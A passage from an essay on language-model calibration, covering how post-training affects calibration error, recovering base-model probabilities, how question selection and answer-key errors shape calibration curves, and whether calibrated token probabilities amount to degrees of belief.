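Actual training stops short of this optimum and usually rewards whole responses, often with written reasoning, so the derivation shows which way training pushes the probabilities but not how far. Reinforcement learning is also not the only cause. Tan and colleagues used trivia questions to test Olmo 2 7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. The base model was better calibrated than any of the later versions, which had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised instruction tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked.

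Much of the error was therefore present before any training on rewards, after a stage that uses log loss like pretraining. Tan and colleagues cite work that attributes this to an overlap between the tuning data and what the model learned in pretraining. This is plausible because, if the tuning examples mostly contain facts the model already knows, it lowers its loss by being nearly certain of every answer, and it may then carry this certainty over to questions it can't answer.

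### Tests where the damage looks smaller

Some measurements show better calibration after post-training. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of seven open models and found that the ECE fell in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. In these cases, they computed confidence from the text of each option rather than its letter.

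The improvement in those cases disappeared when the researchers used the static calibration error, which takes into account the confidence in every option and not only the top one. This error rose or hardly changed. With a different way of scoring the option texts, it fell for a few combinations of model and task, by up to about 6%. But when the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters, the format in which base models have their best results, the error rose for every model on every task.

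OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase on every task and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Because the models have similar architectures, Oh and Hwang think this variation comes mainly from differences in post-training data and algorithms.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Because the comparison is between two generations of models, it doesn't show how post-training changed GPT-4's calibration.

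Poor calibration may also matter less than it seems. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* tested 14 tuned models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Yet the models' top probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. The AUROC averaged 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% of the questions correctly, but only 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% correctly, little better than guessing.

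Accuracy doesn't explain all the variation in AUROC. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B both got about 67% of the questions right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had an AUROC of 0.76 and SOLAR 10.7B had 0.60.

The ranking is useful even if the probabilities themselves are unreliable. The researchers used 20 questions with known answers to choose a cutoff, then counted a model as declining to answer whenever its top probability fell below it. This raised scores substantially under rules that subtract one or two points for a wrong answer and give nothing for declining. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. But they tested only tuned models, so they couldn't compare how well the base models' probabilities would have ranked the same answers, and fine-tuning may have removed some of the information.

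### Going back to the base model

If the base model is calibrated and the tuned model isn't, one could take the answer from the tuned model and the answer's probability from the base model. Tan and colleagues did this by feeding the tuned model's response to its base model and averaging the probabilities the base model gave to the tokens. The table shows the ECE of the tuned model's own probabilities, followed by the ECE of the base model's probabilities for the same responses.

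| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (lettered options) | 0.11 → 0.04 | 0.26 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.21 |

The method works well on MMLU and, for two of the models, on TriviaQA. On the other three sets, which also have free-form answers, it roughly halves the error but leaves confidence off by 16 to 32 percentage points. Averaging over tokens may be part of the problem. If a ten-token answer contains nine predictable tokens with a probability of 1 and one name with a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.93, although the answer is correct only if the name is.

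Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also tried to estimate the base model's probabilities from the tuned model's final hidden state, the long list of numbers from which a model computes its logits. They recorded this state in both models for the same text and trained a linear map from the tuned model's state to the base model's, without using an answer key. They then fed the mapped state into the base model's output layer. The resulting average ECE over all the tests in the table was 0.19, nearly as good as the base model's 0.16.

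For Llama 3.1 8B, a map trained on one question set worked about as well on others, but moving a temperature fitted to labelled answers from one set to another raised the ECE by 0.09 on average. Anthropic's single temperature may therefore be less general than its success on three tests suggests. One temperature can't calibrate a model well on two sets if the model is equally confident on both but much less accurate on one.

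Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, examined where in the network the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B diverge on MMLU. They converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the option letters. When both versions gave the same final answer, their probabilities differed little across the layers, and the main difference was that the tuned version was more confident at the end. When the final answers differed, the probabilities were almost the same in the early layers and then separated sharply at a middle layer.

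Post-training therefore acts roughly like multiplying the logits when it leaves the model's answer unchanged, but not when it changes the answer. Luo and colleagues still use a single temperature to correct both kinds of answer, and choose it by comparing the model before and after post-training on unlabelled questions. This lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029, close to the 0.015 they got by fitting the temperature to labelled answers.

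Of these repairs, a fitted temperature shows the least about what information remains in the tuned model. Suppose a base model correctly gives 90% to the history answers and 50% to the law answers in the earlier example, and post-training raises both to 99%. A temperature that lowers every answer to 70% yields an ECE of 0 on the mixture, but no temperature can restore the difference between the two subjects.

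Probabilities from the base model aren't evidence about the tuned model either, because they come from a separate network. The linear map is stronger evidence, since its only input is the tuned model's hidden state. The map has about 17 million weights for Llama 3.1 8B, so it could in principle have learned a lot by itself. But it learned without answer keys and worked on new question sets, which is hard to explain unless the hidden state still contains much of what the base model used to set its probabilities. Tan and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that post-training doesn't entirely remove the calibration information.

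The map recovers an estimate of the base model's next-token probabilities. The tuned model may still carry those probabilities in some form, but the recovery works equally well whether they were degrees of belief or predictions of an answer key. Poor calibration after tuning also doesn't imply that the model has forgotten something. All six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answered more questions correctly after tuning, including the smaller Gemma model, whose probabilities had become almost useless as forecasts.

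## How the choice of questions shapes calibration

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so the same model's calibration curve can change with the set of questions. Most of the good curves for base models come from exam questions. Whether those models would be as well calibrated on other questions depends on how those questions differ from exam questions.

### Two subjects in one curve

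Calibration errors in different subjects can cancel, as they did for the history and law answers earlier, to an extent that depends on the mix of questions. If a model gives all its top answers 70% and gets 80% of biology questions and 60% of law questions right, it is underconfident on biology and overconfident on law, but on a test with equal numbers of each it is perfectly calibrated overall. The table shows the same model's calibration on other mixtures.

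| Share of biology questions | Share correct at 70% confidence | The model looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | underconfident by 10 points |
| 75% | 75% | underconfident by 5 points |
| 50% | 70% | calibrated |
| 25% | 65% | overconfident by 5 points |
| 0% | 60% | overconfident by 10 points |

A model that was calibrated in each subject would also be calibrated on any mix of those subjects. Per-subject results are therefore much stronger evidence of calibration than a pooled curve. Hendrycks and colleagues published per-subject results for GPT-3, which had large calibration errors in some MMLU subjects. OpenAI's curve for the pretrained GPT-4 pools its questions, so it can't show whether errors like these cancelled out.

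MMLU also has too few questions in many subjects to settle this. With only 100 questions, chance alone can produce errors as large as those in the example.

### City sizes and trick questions

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in people. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. Many of these experiments found that people were overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that this was largely due to the experimenters' choice of questions.

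On their theory, someone who can't recall the answer looks for a cue. If the question is which of two West German cities is larger, one cue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. When only one of the two cities had a team, that city was larger in 91% of cases. A person who has learned this should choose the city with the team and be 91% confident. On randomly chosen pairs of this kind, they would be right about that often. But if an experimenter favors pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the same person will look badly overconfident.

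Quiz writers prefer questions that people tend to get wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong (it is Rome), so it is more likely to appear in a quiz than a comparison of Rome with Berlin.

To test the theory, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 new students, 210 city pairs and the same general-knowledge questions. This time the researchers explicitly told the students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be correct.

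| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

To check whether people are just better at judging their knowledge of cities, the researchers picked 50 of the city pairs that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions. The students were overconfident on these pairs too, with a similar calibration curve. In the first experiment, warning half of the students about overconfidence made no difference to their confidence.

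Random sampling removed the students' average overconfidence but didn't make them well calibrated. In the first experiment, they were right on 90.8% of the city answers they were 100% sure of, and they were underconfident at the low end of the scale. These errors cancelled out in the difference between mean confidence and mean accuracy, which puts all the answers in one bin.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also mention a 1991 study by Peter Juslin, who sampled questions at random from several fields and found that overconfidence was close to zero overall. In 1994 Juslin published his own version of the argument, in which he blamed overconfidence on experimenters' informal selection of almanac questions.

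### Replies to the selection argument

The random city pairs were easier than the general-knowledge questions, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by David Ronis and Frank Yates as evidence that difficulty alone, without trick questions, doesn't explain the results. Participants were more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, although the predictions were harder. Nobody could have picked the games for having misleading answers, because they hadn't been played yet.

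Other results suggest that the selection of questions does not fully explain overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that overconfidence can persist without such selection. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about everyday matters, including their own and others' behaviour, and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. This is evidence against the idea that only obscure questions produce overconfidence. It is weaker evidence against Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation, because everyday questions can still be unrepresentative.

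A third explanation is random error. Suppose someone feels 75% sure of each answer and is right 75% of the time, but reports 65%, 75% or 85% at random. They will still be right 75% of the time at each reported level, so they will look overconfident at 85% and equally underconfident at 65%. Random error can also produce the effect of difficulty. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only report too much confidence, and someone who knows every answer can only report too little. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* similarly uses statistical noise to explain why people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones.

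These explanations are compatible, and both apply to models. If a model has a bias toward the letter A, for instance, its probabilities contain an error unrelated to the question.

### Whether exams are a fair sample for a model

Whether a sample of questions is representative depends on what the forecaster has learned from. The students had learned about cities from ordinary life, where nobody picks pairs to mislead them. A base model has learned what follows "Answer:" largely from quizzes and exams, whose writers had already chosen the questions. For such a model, MMLU may be close to a random sample, so the model need not be overconfident on it, even though examiners select questions much as quiz writers do.

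After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly, a judgment that more closely resembles the model's. In the first experiment, their estimates were too low by an average of about one answer for the general-knowledge questions and about nine for the random city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the students' experience of earlier tests, which led them to expect a typical quiz, like the general-knowledge set.

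A base model might make the same mistake. If quizzes overrepresent surprising answers, a model calibrated on quizzes should give the obvious answer a lower probability than would be accurate for randomly chosen questions. It would then be calibrated on MMLU but underconfident on random city pairs. Researchers could test this by putting all pairs from a list of cities into the lettered format. A large model might still be calibrated on these pairs if it recognised that a program, rather than an examiner, had chosen them.

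### What exam questions have in common

Calibration is easier to achieve and measure on exam questions than on most questions people face. An exam question has one agreed answer, usually one that experts settled long before the model was trained. Questions about whether a policy will work or what a poem means often have no agreed answer, so there may be nothing to compare the model's probability with.

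Examiners also write the wrong options, which need to be plausible enough to tempt someone who half knows the subject. The probability a model gives to the right option depends on how plausible the others are. A model calibrated on typical examiners' options has learned how often such options mislead it, and this rate may not hold for options that someone else writes or that a program draws at random.

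TruthfulQA includes questions with unusually tempting wrong options. One question asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. The answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley, which is who "Elvis" and "rock singer" refer to in nearly all text. OpenAI reports that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, despite scoring much higher on MMLU.

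An exam with an answer key is a familiar kind of document. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-4's art history exam starts with the heading "ANSWER KEY" and a line introducing the exam's answers. A doctor's notes or a client's email may raise the same question as an exam, but neither is followed by a single letter from an answer key.

### Mistakes in the key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. The figure for virology was 57%. These totals include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so the share of questions with the wrong letter in the answer key is smaller.

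Suppose that a share $f$ of the keys list a wrong letter, chosen at random from the other three. If an option is really true with probability $p$, the key lists it with probability

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)\frac{f}{3}.$$

The first term covers true options with a correct key, and the second covers false options that a faulty key marks as correct. With $f = 0.05$, options that are true 95% of the time match the key 90% of the time, and options that are true 70% of the time match it 67% of the time. Options that are true 25% of the time still match it 25% of the time. A model that was perfectly calibrated about the facts would therefore look overconfident, mostly at high confidence.

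Mistakes in MMLU's answer key are not random, and a model may have learned them. If it trained on the web pages that the questions came from, it could give a wrong answer in the key a high probability and still appear well calibrated. Such cases also matter for whether the model's probabilities are degrees of belief. On most subjects, they change an ordinary calibration curve by only a few points, but in virology a model's calibration error would depend heavily on how it handles faulty questions.

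### Test questions in the training text

A model may also have been trained on the test questions, as GPT-4 was on parts of BIG-Bench. For MMLU, OpenAI compared 1,000 randomly chosen questions with GPT-4's pretraining data and estimated that about 0.6% were in it.

OpenAI describes its check for leaked questions in most detail for the professional exams. It took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and counted the question as leaked if any of the strings appeared in the training data. This misses questions that are worded slightly differently in the training data. It can also count a question as leaked when only part of it appears there, and it doesn't check whether the answer appears.

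A model does not necessarily memorise a test question that appears in its training data. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions had a match in the training data. The post-trained GPT-4 answered 64% of those 39 correctly, compared with 84% of the other 61.

If a model has memorised an answer completely, it gives the right letter a probability near 1. Such answers are well calibrated, but they don't show how the model handles uncertainty. Memorised questions can also hide overconfidence on new ones. Suppose a model gives 95% to its answers on 100 new questions and gets 80 right, so it is overconfident by 15 points. If the test also includes 100 memorised questions on which the model gives 95% and is always right, then 180 of the 200 answers are correct, or 90%, and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

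Partial memorisation has the opposite effect in the middle of the curve. If a model gives 60% to answer letters it half remembers, and those letters are always right, it will look underconfident by 40 points on those questions. It is therefore hard to attribute good calibration between about 40% and 70% to memorised answers, though they can easily produce good calibration near 100%. However, GPT-4's curve probably has few forecasts in that middle range.

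At the measured leakage rate of 0.6%, memorisation could hardly have affected GPT-4's calibration curve on MMLU. But the true rate could be several times higher if many leaked copies differ slightly in wording from the original questions, and OpenAI didn't report separate curves for leaked and new questions.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult expert questions, and its makers screened out those that leading models could already answer. Such screening can make any model look overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer 70% on 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. If we keep only those 300, its accuracy is 0% while its confidence is still 70%. Another model that tends to make the same mistakes will also look overconfident on them, though less severely.

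*How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of four OpenAI models on this exam with their results on the easy grade-school problems of GSM8K. All four models are post-trained and reason at length before answering. Their confidence is a percentage they write after the answer, not an answer-token probability. The table shows root-mean-square calibration errors in percentage points.

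| Model | Hard exam: correct | Hard exam: confidence | Hard exam: error | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

The ranking of models depends on the questions. o3 has the lowest calibration error on the hard exam, where it is overconfident by 35 points, and by far the highest on the easy problems, where it is underconfident by 13. On a test with 27% hard exam questions and 73% GSM8K problems, its mean confidence and accuracy would both be about 76%.

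Han and colleagues also replaced each model's stated confidence on the hard exam with a random number between 0 and 100. This gave o3 an error of 36, hardly worse than the 34 from its stated confidence. For the other three models, stated confidence gave much larger errors than the random numbers did. So o3's lower error on the hard exam seems to come mostly from stating lower confidence in general, not from stating higher confidence when its answers are right. All four models are less confident on the hard exam, but the drop is far too small for its difficulty. The prompt also affects the error. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although o3 didn't give the explanation.

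Base models have been better calibrated on hard questions, such as LogiQA in Anthropic's tests and SimpleQA in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. But these studies measured confidence by letter probabilities or repeated sampling, and neither used questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam, so the contrast with o3 can't be attributed to post-training alone.

### Questions without an answer yet

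A model can't have seen the answers to questions about the future, provided that its training really ended before the events. In 2023 dynomight sorted the post-trained GPT-4's written forecasts on Manifold questions into 16 categories. GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports but very badly calibrated on "personal" questions, such as whether the person asking would have taken a certain pledge by July. The 5,000 forecasts were divided into 20 bins per category, with an average of only about 16 forecasts per bin, so the smaller differences between categories are unreliable.

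dynomight couldn't rule out that GPT-4 knew some of the outcomes, but expected such knowledge to improve its resolution more than its calibration. GPT-4 was much better calibrated on politics than on science, yet its resolution was only slightly better, which is some evidence against leakage as the reason for the difference.

*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* entered GPT-4 in a three-month forecasting tournament in 2023. Over 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, while the median human forecast scored 0.07 (lower is better). GPT-4's score did not differ significantly from the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

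Both tests used written probabilities from a post-trained model, so they don't show how well calibrated a base model's letter probabilities would be. The argument from log loss gives less reason to expect good calibration on questions about future events than on exams. When a quiz in the training text asks who won an election, other documents usually report the winner, and the model is uncertain only if it hasn't retained the answer. Before an election, no document contains the answer. A base model has seen many answer keys for past events, but few examples that would teach it how often its guesses about future events are right.

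## The argument from calibration to degrees of belief

If the answers a person is 70% sure of are right 70% of the time, that person seems to have a good sense of what they know. Kadavath and colleagues reason similarly about models. In their view, a model that gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" "must know something about what it knows". For exam answers, the argument goes as follows:

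1. A base model's letter probabilities match how often the options are correct.
2. They can match only if they depend on how likely each option is to be true.
3. The best explanation of this dependence is that the model has a degree of belief in each option, which its letter probability reports.

If all three claims hold, the credence reading is right. Experiments on base models largely support the claim about matching, if "correct" means "listed in the answer key". But a calibration curve doesn't measure truth or belief, so the rest of the argument needs other support.

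### Calibrated tables and overconfident people

Even a printed table can be calibrated. Suppose that in a large collection of four-option questions, the longest option is correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A table listing these two probabilities gives calibrated forecasts for new questions from the same collection. The forecasts also have some resolution, since they give higher probabilities to options that are right more often. But they depend only on length, so calibration doesn't require sensitivity to the options' content, let alone belief in it.

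Such a table can score at most 40%, though, by picking the longest option every time. The pretrained GPT-4 scored more than twice that on MMLU. The claim that the probabilities depend on what is true is much more plausible for a model that is both calibrated and accurate than for one that is only calibrated.

Degrees of belief can be poorly calibrated. The students who were overconfident on Gigerenzer and colleagues' general-knowledge questions still had degrees of belief about the answers. Likewise, a model that is poorly calibrated after post-training may still have them.

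Bayes' rule shows how much calibration can count as evidence. Let $C$ be the finding that a model is calibrated on an exam, $B$ the hypothesis that its letter probabilities report degrees of belief in the options, and $K$ the hypothesis that they only predict the key. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid C)}{P(K \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(C \mid K)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(K)}.$$

Calibration is evidence of belief only if it is more likely when the model has beliefs ($B$) than when it only predicts answer keys ($K$). Training with log loss gives us reason to expect a predictor of keys to be calibrated, whereas believers are often overconfident. If, to take invented numbers, calibration had a probability of 0.8 under $K$ and 0.6 under $B$, finding it would lower the odds of belief by a quarter. One could reply that a believer trained with log loss would be as well calibrated as a predictor, in which case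 the odds would stay the same.

Philosophers and statisticians have mostly used calibration as a standard for judging degrees of belief, which assumes that the forecaster has them. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns from each outcome must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Even a forecaster with very inaccurate opinions has this certainty, because it concerns the forecaster's own expectations.

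Bas van Fraassen argued in *Calibration* (1983) that credences should obey the laws of probability because otherwise they couldn't match the frequencies in any possible course of events. A model's letter probabilities meet part of this requirement automatically, since renormalising them makes them sum to 1, so meeting that part is no evidence that the model has beliefs.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld objected that judging forecasters by their calibration over a short run encourages them to hedge, because they can score better by reporting the success rate for a large class of cases than by using everything they know about the case at hand. Model C did this when it gave every answer 64%. If forecasters can score better by withholding their opinions, calibration is a poor test of whether a stated probability reflects an opinion at all.

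### What new questions require

The best reply for the credence reading starts from accuracy on new questions. Suppose an examiner writes a question today about which of four rivers is the longest and keeps the answer key private. A model can't have copied the key, because its training text doesn't contain it. The two are connected only through the rivers, whose lengths the examiner looked up and other writers described. A model that regularly predicts such keys must carry information about rivers. If the answers it gives 90% probability are right more often than those it gives 60%, this information also comes in degrees, as credences do.

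This reply rebuts the view that the model relies only on superficial patterns, such as the length of the options. It also shows that predicting text and tracking facts are compatible, since tracking the facts is often the best way to predict the text.

However, something can carry information without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow doesn't know anything about it. A dictionary also contains a lot of information, and it seems doubtful that it knows any of it.

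The information could also be about what experts say about rivers. An examiner usually gets the answer from a reference work, so a model that could predict the reference work would predict the answer key equally well. Kadavath and colleagues similarly ask whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

### Whether the information amounts to belief

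Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean "confidence" literally by ruling out two other meanings. The word might be shorthand for a claim about the next token, but researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about all sorts of subjects, not just claims such as "the next token is B". Or it might refer to a number that is useful to engineers whether or not the model has any confidence. But researchers usually say they aim to build honest systems, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that makes sense only if they think there is a real state of confidence to measure.

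Researchers who say that language models have degrees of belief could mean it literally and still be wrong. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they find the current evidence inconclusive. Their main example is a model that finds its way through a simulated environment using text commands and then describes the layout. Degrees of belief about the layout might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

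Keeling and Street don't think evidence from inside the network settles whether models have degrees of belief. Researchers have trained small, separate networks that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a sentence is true, and these do better than chance. As Keeling and Street note, such predictions would also be possible if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences than for false ones. And even a belief-like state might represent a sentence only as true or false, without any degree of confidence.

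Hofweber and colleagues see a different obstacle. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective whenever it is false, whereas someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that they are without making a mistake.

They argue that a base model's internal states are defective only when those states make it worse at predicting text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the training text best, a base model with that picture would be doing what it is supposed to do. An accurate picture is useful for prediction, but on this view it still isn't a set of beliefs.

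Hofweber and colleagues think that some other models may have beliefs, such as models rewarded for truthful answers, connected to a camera, or trained from the start on text selected for being true. This is awkward for the argument from calibration, because the models with well-calibrated letter probabilities are mostly base models, which generally have no beliefs on this view. Post-trained models are among those that may have beliefs, but their letter probabilities are usually worse calibrated.

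One could object that human beliefs have a similar origin. Evolution favoured perception and memory because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and accuracy was a means to that end. If this is enough for human beliefs to aim at truth, it isn't obvious why a model that predicts answer keys by getting the facts right should be different. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what makes truth the standard for a state. They also note that human feedback may hold a model only to what the raters believe to be true.

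### From the letter to the proposition

Even if a base model had credences, its letter probabilities might not reflect them. Keeling and Street test several rules for deriving credences from token probabilities, using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The most refined is Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent.

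Keeling and Street reject even this formula, because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two numbers into one degree of belief.

Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They regard "I am quite sure" as a comment on the speaker's own state. If such comments helped to define the credence, one could no longer ask whether they match it. This defence is reasonable for "I am quite sure that p", which one can split into agreement with p and a comment. It works less well for "probably", because removing the hedge leaves a plain "yes" that the model didn't give.

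Lettered questions mostly avoid this problem, since the solved examples in the prompt make a letter by far the most likely next token. But they don't avoid another of Keeling and Street's objections, that models can give the same answer different probabilities when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, as with "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Anyone who infers the credence from one wording needs a reason to prefer that wording. People's answers depend on wording too, so this doesn't show that models have no credences, but it does make a single letter probability a doubtful measure of a model's credence.

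Hofweber and colleagues limit their formula to what they call revealed belief and say it won't work for models that have learned to lie. This restriction makes the formula unsuitable for the argument from calibration, which is supposed to show that a model's outputs report an internal state. If we define a model's credence by its outputs, the outputs can't misreport it, and calibration adds no evidence that they report it correctly.

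Wagner and Abend object to treating token probabilities as probabilities of events at all. They describe a writer as an agent with beliefs about the world and aims in writing. A perfect base model reproduces what such writers would write, which matches the facts only if their beliefs are accurate and they report them faithfully, and often they don't report them faithfully. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

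Predictions cause a further mismatch. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, people who want to be right as often as possible will predict heads every time. A model that has learned from their predictions should give "heads" a probability of 100%. Wagner and Abend therefore think it is a category error to call it a calibration failure when a post-trained model's probability for its answer exceeds the chance that the answer is right.

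An answer key is different, because whoever wrote it usually knew the answer. In Wagner and Abend's framework, when writers have observed an outcome and always report it faithfully, the probabilities of the text match those of the outcome. Under their argument, a base model's letter probabilities could therefore show how likely the options are to be true, but this depends on what kind of writer the prompt suggests.

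Wagner and Abend count Kadavath and colleagues' paper among the studies that found language models poorly calibrated. The paper did find this for Anthropic's RLHF models before the temperature adjustment, but not for the base models with lettered options. The base model results count against Wagner and Abend's more general claim that questions prompt a model to put all its probability on its best guess, since base models answer lettered questions without doing so.

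Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write out a probability instead. The abstract ICML lists under the title *Position: Express Your Doubts* calls this the only theoretically sound method, though the paper makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. Asking for a probability avoids the problem with the coin, because even an agent that only wants to be right has a reason to write "70%" when asked for the probability of heads. But a written percentage is also text, so a model that had learned to imitate a calibrated person could produce good percentages without having any degrees of belief.

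### Fifty wrong keys

Ordinary exams can't show whether a model tracks the truth or the answer key, because the two nearly always agree. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". To find out which one a model tracks, we need questions whose answer key is wrong in a predictable way.

In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the answer key is right on 950 and wrong on 50, and its mistakes are predictable because many websites have copied them. Two forecasters each put 90% on one option for every question. The first predicts the key, including its mistakes, and its favoured option matches the key 90% of the time. The second reports its beliefs about the subject, and its favoured option is true 90% of the time. Both rates hold within the 950 correctly keyed questions and within the 50 wrongly keyed ones.

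| | Predictor of the key | Believer in the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the key, 950 questions with a right key | 855 | 855 |
| Matches with the key, 50 questions with a wrong key | 45 | about 2 |
| Share matching the key | 90% | about 86% |
| Share true | about 86% | 90% |

On the 50 questions with a wrong key, the believer favours the true option 45 times, and none of these answers match the key. It favours a false option on the other five, and about two of those match. The believer looks overconfident by about 4 percentage points when scored against the key, although it is perfectly calibrated about the facts. The predictor looks overconfident by the same amount when scored against the truth.

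With 1,000 questions, a share of 90% has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a 4-point gap would be noticeable. But a preference for certain letters or an unusual mix of subjects could also produce a gap that large. If only 10 answer keys were predictably wrong, the gap would shrink to 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The 50 questions by themselves are much more informative, since the predictor matches the key on 45 of them and the believer matches it on about two. Researchers could run this test on a base model using Gema and colleagues' list of mistakes in MMLU, although the list would help only where the model could predict the mistake.

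Even then, a match with a wrong key wouldn't prove that the model has no belief about the facts. If many websites repeat a mistake, a model that forms beliefs from websites may believe it, as a person who read them might. The best test questions would therefore be ones the model answers correctly in another setting, for example when it continues an encyclopedia article. If it gave the true answer there and the key's wrong letter in the quiz, the quiz probability could hardly be its degree of belief.

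### Popular misconceptions

Anthropic's largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, where the answer key often contradicts what people say. In earlier tests that did not show the answer options, larger models did worse on this benchmark, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the options were listed with letters.

A model that always gave the most popular claim a high probability would be badly overconfident on this test. The good calibration therefore counts against the crude text-prediction reading that the model just repeats what most people say, but not against the claim that it predicts answer keys. When a quiz lists a well-known misconception next to a less familiar but accurate answer, the misconception is often there as a trap. A good predictor of quizzes would learn this, so the text-prediction reading can also explain Anthropic's result.

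The base version of GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on MMLU but hardly better on TruthfulQA, which fits the text-prediction reading slightly better than the belief reading. If the models' answers expressed their beliefs, we would expect GPT-4, which knows much more, to do clearly better on misconceptions too. But the training text is least reliable on misconceptions, so GPT-4 might have had many of the same false beliefs as GPT-3.5.

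This result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured accuracy, and a model can be calibrated without being accurate.

OpenAI reports that post-training improved GPT-4's performance on measures of factuality but left its average score on multiple-choice exam questions about the same. Perhaps the base model already had much of the relevant information, and post-training made it give the facts where it would otherwise have given what people tend to write. This would support the view that a base model's output can differ from its information about the world. However, post-training might also have taught GPT-4 to avoid claims it was likely to get wrong, which would improve factuality without revealing any hidden knowledge.

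### False examples and mistaken authors

Researchers can more directly distinguish predicting text from holding beliefs about facts by changing the solved examples in a prompt while keeping the question the same. If all the examples have wrong answers, a good predictor of the document should expect another wrong answer, while a believer has no reason to change its mind about the new question. Someone who sees a worksheet that puts Madrid in Italy should trust the worksheet less but remain just as confident that Paris is in France.

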